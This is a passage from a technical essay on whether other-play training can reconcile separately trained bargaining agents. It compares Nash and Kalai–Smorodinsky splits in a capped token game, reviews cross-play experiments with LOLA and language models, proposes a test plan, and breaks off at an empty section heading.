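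Whether the conflict breaks the tie in other-play depends on the objective. If agents maximise the total payoff, returning to the same concert and taking turns by going to the other one both score 3.125 per player over two rounds, because the total is the same whoever gets the better concert. The designer then needs a tie-breaking rule. If agents maximise their own payoffs, training may still find either convention, but the designer can see that taking turns scores higher, at 3.1 against 2.97 for returning to the same concert.

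Ties can return in longer games even when agents maximise their own payoffs. With four rounds that count equally, a player can get their preferred concert in rounds 1 and 3, 1 and 4, or 1 and 2, and all three plans treat both sides equally. *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games* (Bhaskar, 2000) showed that if later rounds count for less, a game with a fixed number of rounds almost always has a unique efficient plan. In an endless game, this holds only if the players are impatient enough. In the earlier paper, Bhaskar put the limit for Bach or Stravinsky at the point where each round counts half as much as the one before. More patient players have infinitely many ways to divide the benefits exactly equally.

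Simplicity can break these ties. For patient players, Kuzmics and colleagues describe a plan that gives each round's better outcome to whoever is behind so far. The resulting order, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and so on, is called the Thue–Morse sequence. Strict alternation is easier to follow, and when each round counts 90% as much as the last, it falls short of an exactly equal division by only about 0.001 per round. Lau and Mui also showed that changing places every round gives higher payoffs than taking longer turns.

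People seem to share this preference for the simple plan. In laboratory games with two or three players, Kuzmics and colleagues found that subjects chose almost evenly between their options until they coordinated, and then overwhelmingly took turns. Separately trained neural networks may not behave this way, so their designers would do well to agree in advance on "take turns every round".

To learn any such plan with other-play, agents need training episodes that contain the whole series of rounds, because a new swap of the players each round would mix up the record of who insisted first.

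### Tags that sustain unequal splits

Bargainers can also tell each other apart by visible features that have nothing to do with the game. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated a population of agents who meet in random pairs and play the Nash demand game, each demanding 30%, 50% or 70% of the available property. Agents remember what their last few opponents demanded and usually make the demand that would do best against them, but occasionally choose at random.

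When the agents all look alike, the only stable norm is for everybody to demand half, but the population can take a very long time to reach it. In one simulation, agents demanded either 70% or 30% for more than a billion periods and averaged about a quarter of the property each. The token game has a similar problem. An agent that has never met anyone who demands half has no reason to try it, because a demand of 70% succeeds against the same opponents and yields more.

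Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent a tag, such as blue or brown eyes, that had no effect on anyone's possible payoffs. A few chance encounters in which blue-eyed agents did better could lead everyone to expect the same in future. Blue-eyed agents then demanded 70% from brown-eyed agents, who did best by accepting 30%. Equal division is more stable than any such norm in the very long run, but the unequal norms could last a long time.

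Player swaps alone would not remove such a norm if the tags are independent of the seats. If a blue-eyed and a brown-eyed agent take seats at random, their eye colours go with them when they trade places, so "blue demands 70%" works as well as before. The designer must also include the symmetry that exchanges the names of the colours. Each agent then sees itself as blue-eyed in half of the training episodes, independently of what its partner sees. Two agents that follow the 70–30 norm together receive nothing in the quarter of episodes where both see themselves as blue-eyed, 60% of the property in the quarter where both see themselves as brown-eyed, and 100% in the other half, an average of 65%. Agents that always demand half receive 100% between them, so other-play favours them.

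Ignoring tags does no harm when the players can divide the property equally, but in a single round of Bach or Stravinsky it leaves both worse off. If everyone follows the rule "go to the blue-eyed player's favourite", the blue-eyed player gets 3 and the brown-eyed player gets 2. Without the rule, each gets at most 1.25 on average. Even the brown-eyed player is therefore better off with the rule, unless the two can toss a shared coin or meet often enough to take turns.

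An agent trained to ignore tags may also have to bargain with a population that uses them. If it has brown eyes and demands half from a blue-eyed partner who demands 70%, both get nothing. If it has blue eyes and demands half, its brown-eyed partner demands only 30%, and a fifth of the property goes unclaimed.

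## Why Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky splits are not relabelings

When both players value all 120 tokens, they can be swapped, so other-play leads to a 60–60 split. The cap on what player 1 can use removes that symmetry and makes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ. Comparing the payoffs shows that neither split is a relabeled version of the other, in the way that "always sign form A" is a relabeled version of "always sign form B". If one were, other-play could still reconcile agents trained on the two solutions.

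### The payoff-pair test

Suppose two players follow a joint policy π and expect payoffs of u₁(π) and u₂(π). A symmetry φ turns π into the relabeled policy φ(π). Because payoffs move with the players, there are only two possibilities:

- If φ leaves the players in their seats, each expects the same payoff as before, and the pair is still (u₁(π), u₂(π)).
- If φ exchanges the players, it exchanges their payoffs too, and the pair becomes (u₂(π), u₁(π)).

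This also holds for strategies that randomise, as *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* points out. It holds in games with several rounds too, because a symmetry matches every course of play with an equally likely one that gives the same rewards, either to the same players or swapped between them.

Relabeled policies therefore have the same two payoffs, though possibly in reverse order. With their own partners, the Nash agents get (60, 60) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky agents get (40, 80). These pairs differ even if one is reversed, so no symmetry turns one policy into the other.

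We can compare whole games in the same way. *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (Ham, 2013) gives an example of two games whose payoff tables look different. One contains the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the other contains (4, 3), (8, 7), (2, 1) and (6, 5). Every pair in the first table appears reversed in the second, and swapping the players and renaming their actions turns one game into the other.

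Failing the test proves that two policies are not relabelings, but policies that aren't relabelings can also pass it. For example, "repeat" and "switch" in the two-round lever game have the same payoffs, yet no symmetry maps one to the other.

| Two policies | Payoff pairs | Same pair up to order? | Relabelings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 60–60 and sign form A, or split 60–60 and sign form B | (60, 60) and (60, 60) | yes | yes, by swapping the forms |
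| Without the cap, split 80–40 or 40–80 | (80, 40) and (40, 80) | yes | yes, by swapping the players |
| "Repeat" or "switch" in the two-round lever game | (½, ½) and (½, ½) | yes | no |
| With the cap, split 47–73 or 31–89 | (47, 73) and (31, 89) | no | no |
| With the cap, split 60–60 (Nash) or 40–80 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | (60, 60) and (40, 80) | no | no |

The test requires exact equality, which may be too strict when designers only have estimates of the payoffs. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* discusses a version of its colour-naming game in which the three better colours pay 11.9, 12 and 12.1 instead of 12 each. No exact symmetry connects these colours, but van Damme argued that the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may justify both players naming the fourth colour, which pays 10. A gap of 20 tokens out of 120 is too large to dismiss as estimation error.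 In the tariff negotiation, the two solutions are so close that designers might not be able to tell them apart. But treating the two tariffs as interchangeable would teach agents to avoid both instead of helping them agree on one.

The test rules out one particular relabeling, but the capped token problem has no symmetries at all except the trivial one. Suppose the players demand whole numbers of tokens in the Nash demand game. Player 2 can get a payoff of 120 and player 1 can't get more than 60, so no symmetry exchanges the players. A symmetry that keeps the players fixed must preserve each demand's maximum payoff. A demand of y tokens earns player 2 at most y, so player 2's demands all have different maximums and no symmetry can relabel them. The same is true of player 1's demands below 60. Demands of 60 or more all have a maximum of 60 for player 1, but each is compatible with a different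 set of player 2's demands, so no symmetry can swap them either.

Other-play is therefore the same as self-play here. All 61 efficient whole-number splits total 120, and which one a training run finds depends on chance. Other-play can still teach the agents to sign the same contract form if one form stands out, but it doesn't determine how they divide the tokens.

A shared tie-breaking function of the kind Treutlein and colleagues propose could choose among the 61 splits. That function could be "maximise the product of the gains" or "give both players the same fraction of their best possible gain". Designers who disagree about fairness would therefore also disagree about which function to share.

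### Interchangeable players have one fair split

If the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ in a convex two-player bargaining problem, as they do in the capped token problem, no symmetry exchanges the players.

A set of possible payoff pairs is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of them. Nash justified assuming convexity by letting the players agree on a lottery. If they can agree on (80, 40) or (40, 80), they can also toss a coin between the two and expect 60 each.

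Suppose some symmetry of the game exchanges the players. Then whenever (a, b) is a possible payoff pair, so is (b, a), and both players get the same payoff if they disagree. Stastny and colleagues use the condition on payoff pairs as their definition of a symmetric game. A solution respects the swap if exchanging the players leaves its payoffs unchanged. Exactly one efficient pair passes this test:

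1. A pair that stays the same when the players trade places must have the form (m, m).
2. No two such pairs can both be efficient, because the one with the larger m is better for both players.
3. Let m be the largest number for which (m, m) is possible. Suppose another possible pair, (a, b), were better for one player and no worse for the other. Then a + b would be more than 2m. The pair (b, a) would also be possible, and a coin toss between the two would give each player (a + b)/2, which is more than m. But m was the largest such number, so no such pair exists and (m, m) is efficient.

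Every efficient and symmetric solution, including the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, must therefore pick (m, m). The third step also shows that no possible pair adds up to more than 2m, so (m, m) also maximizes the utilitarian sum, though other pairs may do so too.

When the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions to a convex two-player bargaining problem differ, every symmetry of the game keeps the players in their roles and preserves each player's payoff. No symmetry can therefore turn one solution into the other, so the two splits are never relabelings of each other. Player swaps, which are other-play's main contribution to bargaining, are symmetries of the game only when the two solutions agree.

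The third step needs convexity because, in a single round of Bach or Stravinsky without a shared coin, every equal outcome the players can reach is inefficient.

The two solutions can also agree when the players are not interchangeable. One example starts with efficient payoffs that run in straight lines from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0), then adds an agreement worth (50, 90). No agreement gives (90, 50), so the players are not interchangeable. But (75, 75) still has the largest product of payoffs and gives both players three quarters of their best possible payoff.

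A proof in Rachmilevitch's *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2012) uses a more general version of this fact. In units where the Nash solution gives both players the same gain, it coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if the players' best possible gains are also equal. In the capped token problem, the Nash solution gives both players 60, but their best possible gains are 60 and 120, so the solutions differ.

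### Two designers, two training games

So far each player has had its own payoff. A designer who wants agents to follow a particular bargaining solution may instead train them on a shared reward based on that solution. In the capped token problem, a Nash designer could reward both agents with the product u₁u₂, and a Kalai–Smorodinsky designer could reward both with the smaller of u₁/60 and u₂/120.

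These rewards create two games that are not isomorphic, as the best and second-best rewards show.

| Shared reward | Best demands | Second-best demands |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the payoffs | 60 and 60 (reward 3,600) | 59 and 61 (reward 3,599) |
| Smaller fraction of the best payoff | 40 and 80 (reward 0.667) | 40 and 79, or 41 and 79 (reward 0.658) |

One pair of demands earns the second-best reward in the first game, while two pairs earn it in the second game. Renaming the demands or measuring the reward in other units can't change these counts.

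Each game taken alone is ideal for other-play because both agents have the same reward and only one joint policy is best. The Nash designer's agents will always demand 60 each, the Kalai–Smorodinsky designer's will always demand 40 and 80, and each designer will see perfect scores when pairing agents from separate runs on the same reward. The two designers' agents will still clash when they meet. Treutlein and colleagues' proof that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal does not apply to that meeting, because it assumes that all designers train on copies of one game.

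If we treat the designers' principles as part of their learning algorithms, both designers have the same game, with a separate payoff for each player, but they use different algorithms. This puts them outside the label-free coordination problem.

### If the units of utility are arbitrary

The payoff-pair test compares player 1's numbers with player 2's, a comparison many bargaining theorists consider meaningless because each player's units are arbitrary. Nash therefore called a problem symmetric if some choice of units makes it look symmetric. A looser definition of a game symmetry could also allow the units to be chosen this way, and more policies would then count as relabelings.

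*Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) distinguishes strict, cardinal and ordinal isomorphisms. Strict isomorphisms preserve the payoffs themselves, cardinal ones allow a positive linear change to each player's payoffs, and ordinal ones preserve only their order. The ordinal kind is too loose for agents that maximise expected payoff. If payoffs of 0, 5 and 8 become 0, 3 and 8, their order is the same, but an agent that preferred a sure middle payoff to an even chance of 0 or 8 now prefers the gamble. The objection is therefore best understood as a case for cardinal symmetries.

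The test need only compare the fraction of the best possible gain that each player gets, instead of the payoffs, since fractions don't depend on units.

| Game | First outcome | Second outcome | Fractions of best gain | Relabelings after rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | utilitarian (4, 1) | egalitarian (2, 2) | (1, ½) and (½, 1) | yes |
| Capped token problem | Nash (60, 60) | Kalai–Smorodinsky (40, 80) | (1, ½) and (⅔, ⅔) | no |

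In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the players get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky and nothing otherwise. Halving player 1's payoffs turns these into (2, 1) and (1, 2), so swapping the players and the names of the concerts now leaves the game unchanged. Under the original payoffs, a utilitarian prefers that both choose Bach and an egalitarian prefers that both choose Stravinsky, but after the rescaling these two outcomes are relabelings of each other. The objection is therefore right about this pair of principles in this game.

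With a shared coin, the only efficient outcome that respects the new symmetry is an even chance of either concert. It is worth (1.5, 1.5) in the new units and (3, 1.5) in the old ones, and both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select it. Without a coin, interchangeable players can do no better than choose each concert half the time. They then average 1.5 and 0.75 in the old units, which is worse for both than agreeing on either concert.

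Rescaling payoffs doesn't make the players in the capped token problem interchangeable. Interchangeable players must have equal maximum payoffs, so the only scale worth trying doubles player 1's payoffs, which makes both maximums 120. The Nash split is then worth (120, 60), and if the players were interchangeable, its mirror image, (60, 120), would also be possible. But player 1 needs 30 tokens to get a payoff of 60 in the new units, which leaves player 2 with only 90.

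In every convex bargaining problem where the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ, no choice of units makes the players interchangeable. If one did, both solutions would pick the same agreement in those units. Because both are scale-invariant, they would also pick the same agreement in the original units.

Utilitarians and egalitarians have good reason to reject the rescaling, because it removes what they care about. A utilitarian prefers Bach because player 1 gains 2 from it and player 2 loses only 1. After the halving, player 1 also gains only 1, so the utilitarian no longer has that reason to prefer Bach. An egalitarian prefers Stravinsky because both players get 2 there, but after the halving player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2.

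Rachmilevitch describes two views in bargaining theory about whether different players' payoffs can be compared. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions belong to the view that payoffs only encode each player's own preferences, so adding two players' payoffs or making them equal has no meaning. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions assume that payoffs measure something comparable, such as how much each player would pay.

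The usual reason for treating units of utility as arbitrary is that nobody can compare satisfaction between people. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) gives this as the motivation for Nash's scale invariance axiom. Rachmilevitch suggests another defence, which works even if such comparisons are possible. When two people divide a pie, scale invariance prevents one from getting a smaller share just because the other would pay more for every slice.

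Splitting the gains equally makes sense only if there is a common currency that is worth the same to both sides, according to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023). Money sometimes comes close to this. Nash showed that his solution gives both bargainers the same money profit if they can pay each other and each values money roughly in proportion to the amount. Training rewards are a weaker basis for comparison when two designers have each chosen a reward scale for convenience.

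### If only the total counts

A designer could also reward both agents with their total payoff, regardless of who gets what. This produces a proper cooperative game and can make the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky splits interchangeable.

Suppose the token players must each choose one of three contracts instead of making free demands, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first contract gives them (60, 60), the second (40, 80) and the third (50, 50), which wastes 20 tokens. If the agents care about their own payoffs, no two contracts are interchangeable, because all three have different payoff pairs. But the totals are 120, 120 and 100, so swapping the first two makes no difference to an agent that receives only the total.

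The summed game is a small version of the lever game. Two agents that choose between the first two contracts match half the time under random relabeling. If agent 1 chooses one of these contracts with probability q₁ and agent 2 does so with probability q₂, the other-play score is

60q₁q₂ + 100(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

This is largest when both probabilities are 0, so other-play picks the third contract.

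| Contract | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Other-play score if both agents always choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash split | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky split | 40 | 80 | 120 | 60 |
| Wasteful equal split | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The third contract guarantees each player 50 tokens. If each designer is equally likely to favour either solution, their agents sign the same contract half the time, and player 1 averages only 25 tokens and player 2 only 35. But both players would get more than 50 from the first contract, and neither designer's principle recommends the third.

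Other-play chooses the third contract because its total is above 60 tokens, not because its payoffs are equal. Without a third contract, the agents would match only half the time and average 60 tokens between them. Other-play would therefore choose any third contract with a higher total, including one that gives 50 tokens to player 1 and only 11 to player 2. The equal payoffs of the first contract could have helped the agents distinguish it from the second, but summing the payoffs hides that equality.

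In this example, both solutions still come from the full token problem. If the designers applied their rules to the three contracts alone, the difference between the solutions would change. The Nash solution would stay at (60, 60), because removing other agreements doesn't affect it. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) extends this property to sets of agreements that need not be convex, and defines the Nash solution on those sets as whatever has the largest product. Here that is the first contract, with a product of 3,600 against 3,200 and 2,500 for the others.

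The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would move, because player 2's best possible payoff falls from 120 to 80. With lotteries between the contracts, giving both players the same fraction of their best payoffs leads to about (51.4, 68.6), which requires choosing the first contract with 57% probability and the second otherwise. Without lotteries, a designer who maximizes the smaller fraction would choose the first contract, just like the Nash designer. A test on a short menu can therefore miss the designers' disagreement about fairness in the full problem.

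### If the symmetries are wider

Expected return symmetries might seem more promising, because they need only turn optimal self-play policies into other optimal ones and don't have to preserve every reward. Muglich and colleagues define them for games in which both players share a single return, so their effect in a bargaining game has to be inferred, and it depends on what replaces the shared return.

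Suppose first that the common reward is the total number of tokens the players receive, and that they again make free demands in the capped token problem. Consider a renaming that swaps player 1's demands of 60 and 40 and player 2's demands of 60 and 80. It swaps the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky splits, leaves the other 59 efficient splits unchanged, and keeps every efficient total at 120. But it is not an ordinary symmetry, because it turns demands of 50 and 60, which fit within the 120 tokens, into demands of 50 and 80, which don't.

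Muglich and colleagues' exact definition probably excludes this renaming, since it covers only policies that explore. A Nash agent that explores will sometimes demand 59 as player 1. This wastes one token with its usual partner, but the deal fails with a renamed partner, who demands 80. However, their algorithm searches for renamings that roughly preserve the return of a few trained policies, and it might accept this one if those policies hardly explored.

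Other-play would then avoid both disputed splits. With random renaming, the Nash policy produces demands of 60 and 60, 60 and 80, 40 and 60, or 40 and 80, for an average score of 85. The Kalai–Smorodinsky policy produces the same demands and the same average. A 50–70 split still scores 120, but so do the 58 other splits that renaming does not change, and other-play cannot choose among them.

Adding more renamings makes the result worse. If the designers include every renaming that reshuffles the 61 efficient splits and leaves player 2's demands below 60 unchanged, then whatever player 1 learns to demand is equally likely to become anything from 0 to 60. Player 1 therefore averages at most 30 tokens. Player 2 does best by demanding 59, the largest demand that keeps its name and always fits. Both players get less than they would from either the Nash split or the Kalai–Smorodinsky split.

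If the players keep their own payoffs, the most natural extension would require a renaming to preserve both players' returns or swap them. The payoff-pair test then applies by definition, and the two splits stay separate. A looser extension could let a renaming turn any efficient equilibrium into any other. Since all 61 splits are efficient equilibria, this looser version would allow the same reshuffling as before, with the same poor outcome if the agents maximise the total.

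Muglich and colleagues propose two criteria for a good set of symmetries. It should relate a policy to the variety of partners it may meet, and it should not relate good policies to poor ones, which no sensible partner would use. In a cooperative game, the shared return determines which policies are poor, but bargainers have no common measure. A Nash designer may regard 40–80 as a poor result for player 1, while a Kalai–Smorodinsky designer regards it as the fair result.

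A designer could also start from the 60–60 policy and include every renaming that leaves it unchanged. Other-play would then select 60–60, because the renamings would disrupt every other split. Muglich and colleagues rule this out in zero-shot coordination because it tailors the symmetries to one policy in one game. In bargaining, it would also settle the dispute in advance, since a designer who favors the Kalai–Smorodinsky split could do the same for 40–80.

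## Testing learned bargainers across training runs

The clashes in the token games were calculated, but experiments with trained agents confirm that separately trained bargainers fail to agree, sometimes by accident and sometimes because their designers had different aims. No published experiment seems to have tested the remedy by training agents with other-play on a bargaining game and pairing agents from different runs.

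### Forty runs of one algorithm

In their March 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA, in which each agent takes into account how its partner learns, on a repeated, asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. Each agent could base its choice only on what both players did in the previous round.

Nearly all of the 40 runs settled near one of three payoff pairs: (4, 1) from always choosing Bach, (2, 2) from always choosing Stravinsky, or (3, 1.5) from alternating. The researchers then drew 40 random pairs of agents from different runs.

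| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Player 1 | Player 2 | Share of the efficient payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, partners from the same run | 2.69 | 1.34 | 90% |
| LOLA, partners from different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 | 45% |
| Both players choose at random | 1.50 | 0.75 | 50% |

The last row and last column are calculations added here for comparison. In a move from one efficient outcome to another, player 1 loses two points for every point player 2 gains, so u₁ + 2u₂ equals 6 at all three efficient outcomes, and dividing u₁ + 2u₂ by 6 gives the share. LOLA agents from different runs did slightly worse than two players who each toss their own coin every round. With only 40 pairs, the difference could be chance, but training clearly did not help these agents with partners from other runs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one cooperative outcome, LOLA agents cooperated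 with partners from other runs as well as their own.

Nobody had given these agents a principle of fairness, so their clashes were accidental. Stastny and colleagues suggest that each agent may have learned to punish departures from the pattern from its own training run, in which case agents from different runs would punish each other.

The (3, 1.5) outcome is both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of this game. If one designer trained an agent perfectly for the first solution and another did so for the second, both agents would aim for the same payoffs, and the designers could wrongly conclude that they agreed about fairness. The game can reveal a clash between utilitarian and egalitarian designers, but even those two outcomes become relabelings of each other if the units of payoff are arbitrary.

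### Training for different welfare functions

A welfare function combines both players' payoffs into a single score for an outcome. The draft's second experiment used approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a method that trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish. The agent follows the first policy until it detects that its partner has defected. Some agents trained on the utilitarian sum of payoffs and others on an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' payoffs. The experiment had 40 runs, and each game lasted 100 rounds.

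| Welfare functions | Partners | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian | different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse | same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse | different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | different runs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Giving the agents the same welfare function removed almost all of the accidental mismatch. With different functions, the agents never met, because one always went to hear Bach and the other Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues explain that the method did not treat this as defection, so neither agent had a reason to change its choice.

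The scores for matching functions are probably slightly inflated because, according to the published paper, the researchers discarded some utilitarian runs that had learned the egalitarian outcome instead. A designer could also discard such runs after a self-play test, but they show that choosing an objective doesn't guarantee that training will achieve it.

The published paper adds a richer game, a variant of the Coin Game. A red player and a blue player move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on the Cooperation coin together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The total payoff is highest if they always take the Cooperation coin, but one player benefits more from it. An inequity-averse agent therefore accepts that the other player will sometimes take a Disagreement coin instead.

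To compare games with different payoffs, Stastny and colleagues use a normalised score. For each welfare function w in the set that the experiment uses, they calculate

(w(π) − w(π_d)) / (max w − w(π_d)),

where π is the pair of policies being scored, π_d is a pair that fails to cooperate, and max w is the highest value that any pair can reach. The normalised score is the largest of these results. A pair scores 1 if it does as well as possible by any one of the welfare functions, and 0 if it does no better than disagreement.

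| Coin Game variant, cross-play | Second player utilitarian | Second player inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| **First player utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **First player inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The two mixed pairings in the Coin Game variant score 0.12 and 0.92, probably because the players who benefit more and less from the Cooperation coin have fixed seats. In one seating, the agents make incompatible claims, and an agent may mistake the other's idea of fairness for defection and punish it. In the other, each agent is willing to accept what its partner's principle gives it. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agents show the same pattern in the token game. Averaging the two Coin Game scores would give 0.52, which is far from the result in either seating.

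LOLA gives weaker evidence in this game. Its runs mostly reached egalitarian outcomes, so the researchers labelled runs "utilitarian" if they came slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome. Pairs with different labels did only slightly worse than pairs with the same label, which is unsurprising when the labels mark such a small difference.

The normalised score also fails to separate waste from unfairness. Suppose we apply it to the capped token game with two welfare functions. One is the Nash product, and the other is the smaller of the two players' payoffs, with each payoff measured as a fraction of the most that player could get. Payoffs of 40 and 60 score 0.75 even though they waste 20 tokens, while payoffs of 20 and 100 waste nothing but score 0.56, because neither function favours them. A test of whether agents can agree should therefore count waste directly.

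In these experiments, the researchers did not train any agents for the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. According to the draft, they picked their two functions largely for convenience. Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards over time, and the product of two players' long-run payoffs is not such a sum. A single-round game avoids this difficulty because the designer can use the product as the reward.

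### Bargaining between language models

More recent experiments mostly use language models already trained for general use. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test with unfamiliar partners. It uses a game called the Bargaining Table, in which two players have squares on a nine-by-nine board with several disks on it, each worth points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, its new owner gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

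Aharon and colleagues paired the choices of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models with choices university students had made in an earlier study. The table gives the combined payoff over all the boards. Where there are two figures, they are for the two seats the model or rule can occupy.

| Players | Combined payoff |
|---|---|
| Two people | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss and a person | 60.8 or 61.3 |
| A rule that gives each disk to the nearer player, and a person | 65.6 or 75.7 |
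| A rule that claims every disk, and a person | 26.4 or 29.6 |
| Two rules that claim every disk | −41.6 |

GPT-oss-120B and the smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about the same in the blue seat, roughly 28.5 points. But the larger model's human partners averaged 32.0 points, compared with 18.8 for the smaller model's partners. This difference is visible only when the partners' payoffs are measured as well as the model's. Longer reasoning did not improve the results.

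Distance has no effect on the payoffs, but it helps players agree here because it suggests an owner for each disk. Other-play could remove this help. If two disks have the same value, swapping them is a symmetry of the game, so an agent trained with the full list of symmetries would learn not to tell them apart by position. The study doesn't test this, and it uses recorded human choices instead of pairing agents from separate training runs.

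In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), sixteen models each played all the others and themselves in many games, including a Nash demand game for 100 tokens. Their average demands against each other ranged from 32% to 51%. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%, and two players who always asked for those amounts would leave between 18 and 36 tokens unclaimed. Two players who always asked for 51 would get nothing. Average demands don't show how often either outcome occurred. The game is also symmetric, so every impartial rule recommends 50–50, and agreement in it doesn't show how the models would treat a player with a cap.

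Even copies of the same model can fail to coordinate. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each model that its partner was a copy and had the two play single-round games. They scored results from −1 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. In Bach or Stravinsky, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 0.5, while the small open-weight model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which has language models play games built around AI safety risks, found that the models that did best with their own copies lost the most when paired with other models.

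Bargaining can fail because of which plan is proposed, even without rival ideas of fairness. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), one model played three representatives, one of whom chose a single plan for all three to vote on. Any of them could veto it. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, but the proposer offered one of those in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, this rose to 31 of 60. The voters accepted every plan that benefited everyone and vetoed all the others, so the failures were due to the proposer's choice of plan.

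The rules of a game can also hide bargaining failures. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to split items. Ordinary training made the models greedy, while a method related to LOLA taught them to cooperate without letting greedy partners exploit them. When two demands together exceeded the supply, the rules scaled both down in proportion. In the token game, demands of 60 and 80 would then yield about 51 and 69 tokens instead of nothing. This rule helps training because agents learn something from every round, but it would make a Nash agent and a Kalai–Smorodinsky agent seem compatible even when their demands conflict.

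### A test using the token games

Muglich and colleagues describe the usual test of zero-shot coordination as pairing agents whose designers agreed only on a learning rule. A bargaining version needs a game in which the principles conflict, and it must record more than a single average. The following plan uses the Nash demand game with whole-number demands from 0 to 120.

1. Set up two versions of the game, one with the cap on what player 1 can use and one without it.
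2. Simulate at least 30 designers for each training method. Give each designer different random seeds and a different starting policy, and preferably a separately written program.
3. In both versions, train some designers' agents with self-play and others with other-play, with each agent maximising its own payoff. Include the player swap in the uncapped version. The capped version has no symmetries to include.
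4. In the capped version, also train agents on two shared rewards: the product of the payoffs for Nash designers, and the smaller fraction of the best possible payoff for Kalai–Smorodinsky designers. Train half of each group with other-play.
5. Let each designer train about eight times and keep the policy with the highest training score, since other-play can get stuck on unequal splits in the uncapped version.
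6. Build a cross-play matrix with a row for each designer's player 1 and a column for each designer's player 2.
7. For each cell, record both payoffs, how often the demands conflict, and how many tokens go unclaimed when they don't.
8. Group the designers by the payoff pair that their agents reach with their own partners, and report the results for every combination of groups.

The last three steps take almost no compute. In a one-round game, an agent is a list of 121 probabilities, one for each demand, so a short program can calculate every cell exactly without playing any games.

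Hu and colleagues summarise a cross-play matrix by averaging every cell off the diagonal. That suits a game like Hanabi, where both players share a score, but in bargaining the two seatings of the same pair can fail in opposite ways. If one run settles on 47–73 and another on 31–89, their demands conflict in one seating, but in the other they add up to 104 and leave 16 tokens unclaimed. Any two runs that settle on different efficient splits will conflict in one seating and leave the difference between the splits unclaimed in the other. Sorting the rows and columns by player 1's share puts all the conflicts on one side of the diagonal.

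The designer can also test whether the other-play code works by adding a second step to the capped version, in which agents choose among two identical contract forms and a third with a small fee. Other-play agents with the best training scores should all sign the third form. If they don't, the code is faulty, and its failure to reconcile two fairness principles would not be evidence against other-play.

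### What the argument predicts

The predictions below leave out the extra step with the forms and assume that training succeeds, so that agents claim all 120 tokens with their own partners.

| Version | Player 1's training | Player 2's training | Conflicting demands | Unclaimed tokens when demands fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | self-play | self-play, another run | in one of the two seatings whenever the splits differ | the difference between the splits |
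| Uncapped | other-play | other-play, another run | never | 0 |
| Capped | self-play or other-play | the same method, another run | in one of the two seatings whenever the splits differ | the difference between the splits |
| Capped | Nash reward | Nash reward | never | 0 |
| Capped | Kalai–Smorodinsky reward | Kalai–Smorodinsky reward | never | 0 |
| Capped | Nash reward | Kalai–Smorodinsky reward | always | – |
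| Capped | Kalai–Smorodinsky reward | Nash reward | never | 20 |

The last four rows should be the same with and without other-play, because each of those rewards has only one best pair of demands.

The claim that other-play cannot reconcile the two solutions depends on the last two rows. The claim would be false if other-play made conflicts rare between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agents while each kind still reached its own solution with partners of its own kind. The second condition is needed because if both kinds had moved to a split of 50–70, they would rarely conflict, but only because training had failed to produce the solution either designer asked for. The payoff pairs from step 8 would show such a shift.

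If other-play agents with training scores of 120 clashed in the uncapped version, that would mean the program was applying the player swap incorrectly. If self-play and other-play gave clearly different results in the capped version, the designer must have included a relabeling that isn't a symmetry of the game.

The least certain prediction is that separate self-play runs will settle on different splits, which the argument does not guarantee. If every self-play run in the uncapped version ended at 60–60, other-play would have no conflicting conventions to fix there. That result would be evidence against the usefulness of other-play, but not against the reasoning behind it.

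### Ways to get a misleading result

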